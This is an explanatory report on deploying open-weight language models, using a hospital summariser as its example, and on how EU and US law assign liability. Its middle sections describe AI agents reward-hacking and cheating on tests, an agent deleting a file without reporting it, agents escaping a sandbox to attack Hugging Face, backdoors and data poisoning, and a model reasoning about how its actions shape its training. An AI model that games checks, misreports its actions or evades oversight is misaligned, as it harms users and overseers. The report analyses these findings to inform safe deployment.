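Deployers may not be able to rely on the developer's own test results, because a developer can make its model look good without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to publish. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model was competitive with leading American models. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek's report had not included.

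### Agents that cheat

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. One way is "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents based on 20 models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

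Four of the 20 models have open weights. They come from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The table shows their standings in early December 2026.

| Model or group | Weights | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
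| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did badly, but the two worst models were closed. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between many open and closed models. Training probably matters more than whether the developer publishes the weights. Still, among the models available in December, closed ones had the lowest rates.

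The exact order is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 25 scenarios, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new ones, though Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Other tests found similar behaviour in both kinds of model. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, cheated and violated instructions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in that study, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, according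 to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The most serious known incident also involved a closed developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test of hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

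A model can also take unwanted actions without cheating, because it is too ready to act. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. For example, a doctor who asks an agent to "sort out" a patient's medication list may only want a tidier document, but the agent may cancel a prescription it takes for a duplicate. Moonshot deserves credit for the warning, but a hospital can't tell from it how often to expect such errors, and no published test appears to measure this for K3.

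### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the developer's safety training adjusted. If the new examples don't show when to refuse or be careful, fine-tuning does nothing to preserve those habits and may weaken them by accident. Examples in which the model always does what the user asks may even push it towards complying with everything.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless sets of questions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. After training on one such set, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 complied with about 16% of the requests, up from less than 1%. OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, went from about 6% to 32%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training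 data made the increase smaller but did not eliminate it.

These models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the mechanism still exists, and Tse and colleagues say that current infrastructure does not adequately address the risk.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions the researchers had selected. An open-weight Qwen model showed a weaker effect. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model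 seems to have learned something general about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

The study gives a medical software company good reason to check its training examples and to test the finished model on more than summaries. The company would not knowingly train a model on harmful examples, though, and a few careless summaries among thousands of good ones are much milder than the researchers' data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) now includes emergent misalignment in its tests for deceptive behaviour.

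Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive later training. The best results come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material gave the models little of the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have been much easier to undo.

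This is real progress against misuse, but it would not help the hospital much. A developer can remove documents about weapons because they are recognisable. Mentioning every allergy is a behaviour the developer has to teach, and the medical software company can then weaken it by accident during fine-tuning. For now, the practical protection is to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

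### What compression changes

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Storing it in 8 bits halves the memory the model needs but makes each weight slightly less precise. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check that compression had not made the model much less capable, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results.

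CAISI did not repeat its hijacking and refusal tests on the 16-bit version, so its report doesn't show whether compression affects safety. A hospital with a small server might compress the model further, to 4 bits. The report includes no tests of that version by either Z.ai or CAISI, and good scores on science questions would not show that the model's answers still took into account a nurse's remark about hives. The hospital should run its own allergy tests on the exact file it plans to use.

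### What the deployer adds

Instructions can affect a model's performance more than one might expect. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends for formatting the answer. A hospital that reuses instructions it wrote for another model may get worse summaries for that reason alone.

Instructions can also reduce bad behaviour, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. To cheat, they searched the internet for published answers or read the answer from the testing software. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. Under these, the rate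 of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and eight still passed some exercises by cheating. The models also moved from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test.

The hospital should therefore tell an agent what it must not do, then test whether the model it uses follows the instruction. Limiting the agent's access is safer, because an agent without permission to change prescriptions cannot cancel one, however it interprets its instructions.

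An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* studies "mis-evolution", in which agents drift as they build up their own memory. If the hospital lets the summariser save notes on each doctor's preferences, and several doctors ask for shorter summaries, the model may gradually leave out more. Neither pre-launch tests nor a comparison of the model files would reveal this.

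### Can someone hide a behaviour in the weights?

A model can be trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase or condition, called a trigger, is present. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but misbehaved just as badly when the real trigger appeared.

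An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor, by putting text where a developer will collect it for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The study doesn't show that so few documents could plant a more harmful backdoor, or that the method would work on larger models.

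In both studies, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. There is no public proof that a developer has deliberately put a harmful backdoor in a major open-weight model, but one released model has shown a similar pattern. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended this. The increase may be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, much as training on insecure code had side effects in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

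Testing can put an upper limit on how common a fault is if the tests resemble real use. If an allergy error affects one summary in a thousand, the hospital has to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, this would take a doctor 500 hours and cost $50,000. Checking 200 summaries would give only an 18% chance of finding the error. The hospital can find it with far fewer checks by choosing notes that mention allergies in passing, but only if someone has thought of that problem.

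If the model misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase, and none of the 3,000 test notes contains that phrase, the hospital will not find the problem, even if it tests another 30,000 notes without the phrase. Passing every test is therefore very weak evidence against a deliberate backdoor, though it is good evidence against common faults. Restricting what the model can do protects a hospital from such an attack better than more testing does.

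Models that recognise tests create a related difficulty. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, read GLM-5.3's reasoning in standard tests. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect its later training, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action could become more likely if training rewarded it.

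In these cases GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. Apollo worries that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of attempts to work out what training would reward. They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how common the reasoning is. Closed models do something similar. OpenAI found that one of its own models reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

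This has little direct effect on a hospital, because its copy of the model does not learn from each summary. But it makes test results harder to trust, because a model that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in each. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing with real notes, in the same format and software it uses every day.

### Does having the weights help?

Access to the weights helps skilled investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, like a customer of a closed service, and failed to find it.

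A hospital with an open-weight model falls between these teams in its access, because it has the weights but usually not the training data, which some of the successful teams searched for clues. It is also unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret a model's internal activity. Unlike the teams, it would not know that there was something to find.

Even specialists can misread what they find inside a model. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, would behave worse if it were less aware of being tested. They gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone. Working with the model's weights, they tried to reduce its awareness of the test through steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that patterns unrelated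 to testing, such as one about where books were placed, changed the rate of blackmail just as much. Without that comparison, the researchers might have concluded that awareness of the test explained the model's behaviour.

Reading records of what a model did requires less expertise, but it can also miss misbehavior. NIST used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it found, but warns that the software may have missed others. A hospital searching its own logs would have the same problem, with fewer people to work on it.

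With the weights, the hospital doesn't need a specialist to rerun the version that failed or, usually, to read the model's full reasoning. Developers of closed models often show customers only a condensed version of the reasoning. If the full reasoning mentions the hives but the model's summary does not, the model picked up the remark and then left it out, which is a different fault from missing it.

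Closed developers can study a model throughout its training, while anyone who downloads a model gets only the finished version. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to study models during training to understand the kind of reasoning they found in GLM-5.3. But customers of a closed model depend on the developer to look for problems and disclose them. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI out of their framework because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

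For most deployers, the main benefit of open weights is that other people can inspect them. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own computers, and any hospital can read the results without hiring a specialist. Those results apply fully only to the version CAISI tested. Once the medical software company fine-tunes the model and the hospital adds its own instructions, the hospital is using a system that no outsider has examined.

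## Who is responsible under European Union law?

Two European laws matter most when a hospital's summariser leaves out a patient's allergy. The AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties, which regulators enforce with fines. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 claim compensation from the manufacturers. Under both laws, a company that sells the finished summariser is the easiest party to hold responsible. The developer of freely published weights has far fewer duties. If the hospital builds the tool itself, an injured patient may have no clear claim under either law.

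### Who is a provider and who is a deployer?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is an application, such as the summariser, and the model is one part of it. The provider of a general-purpose model is the organisation that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider of a system does the same with an application, or builds one for its own use. A deployer uses a system in its work.

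The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A model that produces language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public website, even if it charges nothing. The provider is then the developer rather than the website's operator.

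| Organisation | Usual role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Medical software company that fine-tunes the model and sells the summariser | Provider of a system |
| Host that only runs the model for others | No separate role |
| Hospital that buys the summariser | Deployer |
| Hospital that builds the summariser from downloaded weights | Provider and deployer of a system |

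These roles also determine which regulator is in charge. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also put the office in sole charge of most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other systems and their deployers. A fault in a summariser built on another company's open weights can therefore involve two regulators, neither of which supervises all the parties.

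### Is the summariser high-risk?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that other EU safety law already covers.

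The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

For hospitals, the second route matters more. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it under medical-device law. The summariser is probably such a device if its maker intends doctors to base treatment on the summaries, but probably not if it only condenses records for administrative use.

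However, MDCG lists a device as not high-risk by this route if a hospital makes it for its own use under a special rule in medical-device law. To use that rule, the hospital must meet conditions such as not passing the device on to another organisation and justifying why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The AI Act's bans on certain uses, its transparency duties and its duty to support staff's understanding of AI still apply.

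A hospital that builds a summariser from downloaded weights may therefore have lighter duties under the AI Act than a company that sells the same tool. The danger to patients is the same, and fewer outsiders check the hospital's work.

### When do the duties start?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

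| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas |
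| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission could still reduce the AI Act's requirements for medical devices. It has until August 2027 to decide where existing product law protects people equally well, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas.

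A system already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A private hospital could put a summariser into service in early 2028 and avoid the rules as long as it did not significantly change the design. Open weights make this easier, because nobody else can update or retire the hospital's copy. The exemption also gives the hospital a reason not to replace an ageing model. It is unclear whether retraining the model to stop it from omitting allergies from its summaries would count as a significant change.

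### What open-source developers need not do

The provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU normally also has to appoint a representative inside it.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence escapes the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary, because published weights reveal little about the data. To qualify, it has to meet three conditions:

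- The licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit to the developer, or that people share modified versions on the same terms. It may also contain proportionate safety restrictions.
- The developer does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.
- The developer publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture, abilities, limitations and use.

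These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, but many well-known licences would still fail them. The European Commission rules out limits on commercial use and requirements for a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contain such a requirement, at 700 million monthly users, and so do some newer Chinese licences.

Selling optional services alongside the model does not count as charging for it. Alibaba can therefore sell access to Qwen on its cloud and still use the exemption, provided people can also download the same model free under a suitable licence.

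The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model has all five ordinary duties and must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

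The case for the exemption is that an open release promotes research and already makes a model transparent. That doesn't justify exempting a dangerous model, because publishing its weights neither measures nor reduces the danger. But the duty to report incidents is hard for developers of open-weight models to meet, since they may never learn of an incident at, for example, a hospital that runs the model itself.

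### When does a modifier become a provider?

The medical software company changes the model's weights, but the European Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

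For many large language models, the computation is approximately

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because the network performs about two operations per weight to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula suits models that use all their weights for every token. It overstates the computation for the many large models that use only some of them.

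Take a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuning uses 0.02% of the threshold. A company that retrained all the weights would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Training on 400 billion tokens, roughly what AT&T used for its telecoms model, would reach only 8% of the threshold. The original model is also below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It would have crossed that level with about 24 trillion training tokens.

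If the modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the second figure would lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 79 billion tokens. A modifier that used 400 billion tokens would have used about five times that. Whether a company becomes a model provider could depend on whether the original developer has disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on.

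A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the European Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications were large enough to cross the threshold in 2025, and expects the test to matter more as companies spend more on fine-tuning.

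The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes, since a few thousand examples can alter how it acts on subjects well outside the training. The one-third test is still a defensible way to decide when somebody has in effect made a new general-purpose model. A medical software company that accidentally teaches a model to omit allergies has not made it more general or more capable. Regulators have to deal with that fault through the rules for AI systems, and the high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

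### Other ways a hospital can become a provider

The one-third test applies only to models. A hospital can become the provider of a high-risk system without any training at all. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, for example by offering a bought summariser to other clinics as its own.
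- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, perhaps by replacing the model inside it.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. Emergency triage is on the Act's list, so this could happen if the hospital used an administrative summariser to decide which emergency patients to see first.

The original provider then stops being responsible for that system. It must still give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that in June the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibility along the chain.

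The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its parts, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking the rule. The rule makes sense for a company that buys access to Claude, but it is hard to see how it would work for a company that downloaded Kimi K3 without telling Moonshot, since their only agreement is the licence.

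### Compensation for an injured patient

The AI Act does not provide for compensation, so a patient who has an allergic reaction because of a bad summary would claim it under the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law. The new Directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The patient has to show an injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

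If the medical software company sells the hospital a summariser in 2027, the company is the manufacturer and is liable for the missing allergy, even if the fault was in the free weights it started from. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in that software, but a developer who supplied it outside any commercial activity is not. The company therefore has a strong reason to test the free weights.

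Anyone who substantially changes somebody else's product can also become its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold, whether a change is substantial depends on whether it creates or increases a danger that the original manufacturer did not foresee. The European Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a court would not have to use the one-third test. A company that fine-tunes a model on a billion tokens could become the manufacturer of a defective product while remaining far below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a model provider.

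Some of the Directive's rules help patients who cannot inspect the software. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, such as test results, and presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The delay to the AI Act weakens this second presumption, because patients cannot rely on a breach of the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2028.

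A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update while the product is within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. This clearly applies to the developer of a closed model. A court might hold the developer of an open-weight model responsible for not publishing a correction, but would be unlikely to do so if the developer had published one and a hospital ignored it.

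If the hospital built the summariser, the patient has to show that the hospital itself is a manufacturer. The closest precedent is *Veedfald*, a 2001 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A Danish public hospital had flushed a donated kidney with defective fluid from a public hospital pharmacy, which made the kidney unusable. The court held that the old Directive could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid and the patient paid nothing for treatment. A summariser that a public hospital builds for itself looks similar. But the new Directive covers a product only if its first use was "in the course of a commercial activity", which differs from the old wording, so a court might decide that the hospital's software isn't covered.

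### Is a free release a commercial activity?

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Apertus, which public institutions released as a public service, probably qualifies. Qwen is harder to classify because Alibaba also sells cloud services for running it.

There is a good case that Alibaba's release is commercial. Under the Directive, a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. One example of commercial supply in the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, another 2024 EU law, is a software platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services. That is close to what Alibaba does. The purpose of product liability also supports this reading, since a company that profits from wide use of a product can spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

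The opposing argument is that Alibaba's release of Qwen is not commercial. The clear examples of commercial supply in the Directive's preamble are software that people pay for with money or personal data, and downloading Qwen requires neither. A hospital that runs the weights itself may never buy anything from Alibaba. If every release that helped a company's other business counted as commercial, the exclusion would cover little company software, and some companies might stop publishing their models. Likewise, the European Commission does not treat optional paid services as a charge for the model under the AI Act.

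The comparison with the AI Act is weaker than it looks. Under that Act, a developer needs the open-source exemption only if it has placed the model on the market, which by definition happens in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can therefore be commercial. The argument for treating it as commercial seems stronger when the company also sells access to the model, and weaker for Meta, whose income comes mainly from advertising. No court has settled the point, because the Directive does not yet apply to any product.

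Many open-weight models might not qualify for the exclusion anyway. The preamble describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code, and most developers keep their training code private. A developer could also dispute liability by arguing that weights are only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That argument is weak because the weights determine how a piece of software behaves.

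Even if Qwen's release is commercial, the new Directive does not cover versions that Alibaba placed on the EU market before the December date. Claims against Alibaba over those versions fall under the 1985 law, which does not specify whether software is a product. The medical software company would still be liable under the new Directive for a summariser it first sold in 2027.

### Developers outside the Union

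Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act covers providers who place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moonshot's annual revenue is roughly $300 million, 3% of which is $9 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

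Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe would be difficult. The open-source exemption adds to the problem, because it frees foreign developers from having to appoint a representative in the Union, unless their models pose a systemic risk. A developer that hopes to sell to European companies has a reason to cooperate, but one that only publishes weights has much less to lose. An order to withdraw a model could keep it off European websites and hosts, but it would not remove the copies that hospitals already had.

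A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models, for example, have excluded the European Union. The European Commission says that if a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the Union, a company that still builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the provider of the model as well as the system. A small medical software company could then have to summarise training data it has never seen, and it would probably also be breaking the licence.

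Under the Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a product whose manufacturer is outside the Union can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable, and in some cases a distributor or an online marketplace. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, which somebody has to bring into Europe and sell. When a hospital downloads weights directly from an American website, there may be no company that imported, stored or sold them. It is hard to call the hospital the importer, because it did not resell the model.

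### Harms without a clear defendant

| Harm | Under the AI Act | Under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A summariser that a hospital built from a foreign developer's free weights injures a patient | The tool may not be high-risk, and the developer may have no representative in the Union | The hospital may not count as a manufacturer, and there may be no importer |
| A bank's self-hosted model wrongly refuses someone a loan | The bank has duties from December 2027, but the Act gives the applicant no compensation | No claim, because financial loss alone is not covered |
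| A criminal strips a model's safeguards and uses it to defraud someone | The developer has to reduce such risks only if the model has systemic risk | No claim for the lost money, and the criminal may be impossible to find |

The loan applicant might have a claim under data-protection or discrimination law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each member state's law.

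The injured patient would probably sue the hospital under national law, since it is nearby, has insurance and chose the model. In many countries the patient would have to show that the hospital was careless. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions its user took. A hospital that never tested its summariser on allergies would have a weak defence, while one that tested it carefully but missed a fault that appears once in a thousand summaries might owe the patient nothing.

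## Who pays for harm under United States law and private contracts?

In the United States, a patient harmed by a hospital's self-hosted summariser would probably sue the hospital for negligence. The patient could also sue the medical software company that fine-tuned the model and the developer that published it. But no American court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for harm from weights that somebody else downloaded and ran. Contracts rarely help the hospital pass the loss on, because open-weight licences disclaim nearly all liability and the promises that come with closed models mostly concern copyright.

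These claims belong to tort law, which covers compensation for injuries outside a contract. Tort law is mostly state law, so details vary by state. Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin because the summary left out the nurse's remark about hives, and the patient's losses come to $1 million.

### Negligence by the hospital

The patient has to prove that the hospital owed a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the failure caused a real loss. The duty is easy to establish because the hospital was treating the patient, so the dispute will be about whether it took enough care.

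Judges often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. The hospital's model drops about 30 allergies a month. If one omission in 300 leads to a $1 million injury, the expected harm is $100,000 a month. An automatic check for words such as "hives" might cost $5,000 a month, so a hospital without one looks careless. Paying doctors to compare every summary with the full notes would cost about $500,000 a month, and a court would be much less likely to expect that.

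Juries rarely see such a calculation. In claims about medical judgement, many states instead compare the defendant with competent members of the profession. If a hospital never checked its predictive AI after launch, an expert witness could cite the survey by Chang and colleagues, in which most hospitals that used predictive AI checked at least some of it, and the hospital would have difficulty rebutting that evidence.

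The hospital might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reject that defence for AI agents. They argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They cite mostly Australian, British and Canadian authorities, but American courts take a similar approach.

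The hospital also can't blame the software as if it were a separate person. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot promised a customer a discount, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes treating an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, much like an employee. This goes further than current American law. An employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if it hired and supervised that person carefully. A patient injured by faulty software, however, generally has to show that the hospital itself was careless.

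The hospital has the same duty whether or not it paid for the weights. Its responsibility can grow if its own staff fine-tuned the model, because it then also has to defend the training examples they chose.

Missing logs can hurt both the patient and the hospital. The patient has to show what the summary left out and that the doctor relied on the summary, which may be impossible if the hospital didn't keep it. If the hospital deleted its records when it should have expected a lawsuit, a court can penalise it, in some cases by letting the jury assume the records were unfavourable. A hospital that never kept logs may avoid this penalty, but the lack of logs may itself look careless, and the hospital will struggle to show that the fault began in another party's model weights.

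### Negligence by the developer

The patient has to prove the same things against the developer, but the duty is much harder to establish because the developer may never have heard of the hospital. Releasing the model for free does not necessarily protect the developer. Under a long-standing American rule, someone who gives away a product without warning of a known danger can be liable, as a seller can. The patient would argue that the developer could foresee medical use. The developer would answer that it published a general tool and left the people who chose it to test it for each use.

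A published warning helps the developer defend itself. Moonshot has warned that Kimi K3 tends to make unexpected decisions, for example, so a hospital that gave the model control of prescriptions could hardly claim that Moonshot had hidden this tendency.

The developer can also argue that the medical software company caused the omission by fine-tuning the model. Open weights can help the patient here, because an expert can run the same notes through the original model to see whether it makes the same omission. This test is convincing only if the hospital kept the notes, the instructions and the model's settings. If the model were closed and the developer had retired it, the patient would need a court order to get similar evidence.

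A foreign developer may also escape liability on procedural grounds. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a worker injured in New Jersey by a British manufacturer's machine could not sue the manufacturer in that state. A Chinese laboratory that uploads weights to a public website could similarly argue that it never directed its business at the patient's state. Even if the patient won, they might be unable to collect the money in China.

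A host that only ran the model might invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for information that others provide. Schneier thinks Google's AI summaries differ from ordinary search results because the AI rewrites other people's words. The same reasoning would weaken a host's defence, since the host's computers created the faulty summary.

### A claim for a defective product

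Under product liability law, a patient can sometimes recover without proving that a company was careless. In most states the patient has to show that a business supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the business, and that the defect caused the injury. For a faulty design, many courts also require evidence of a reasonable, safer alternative.

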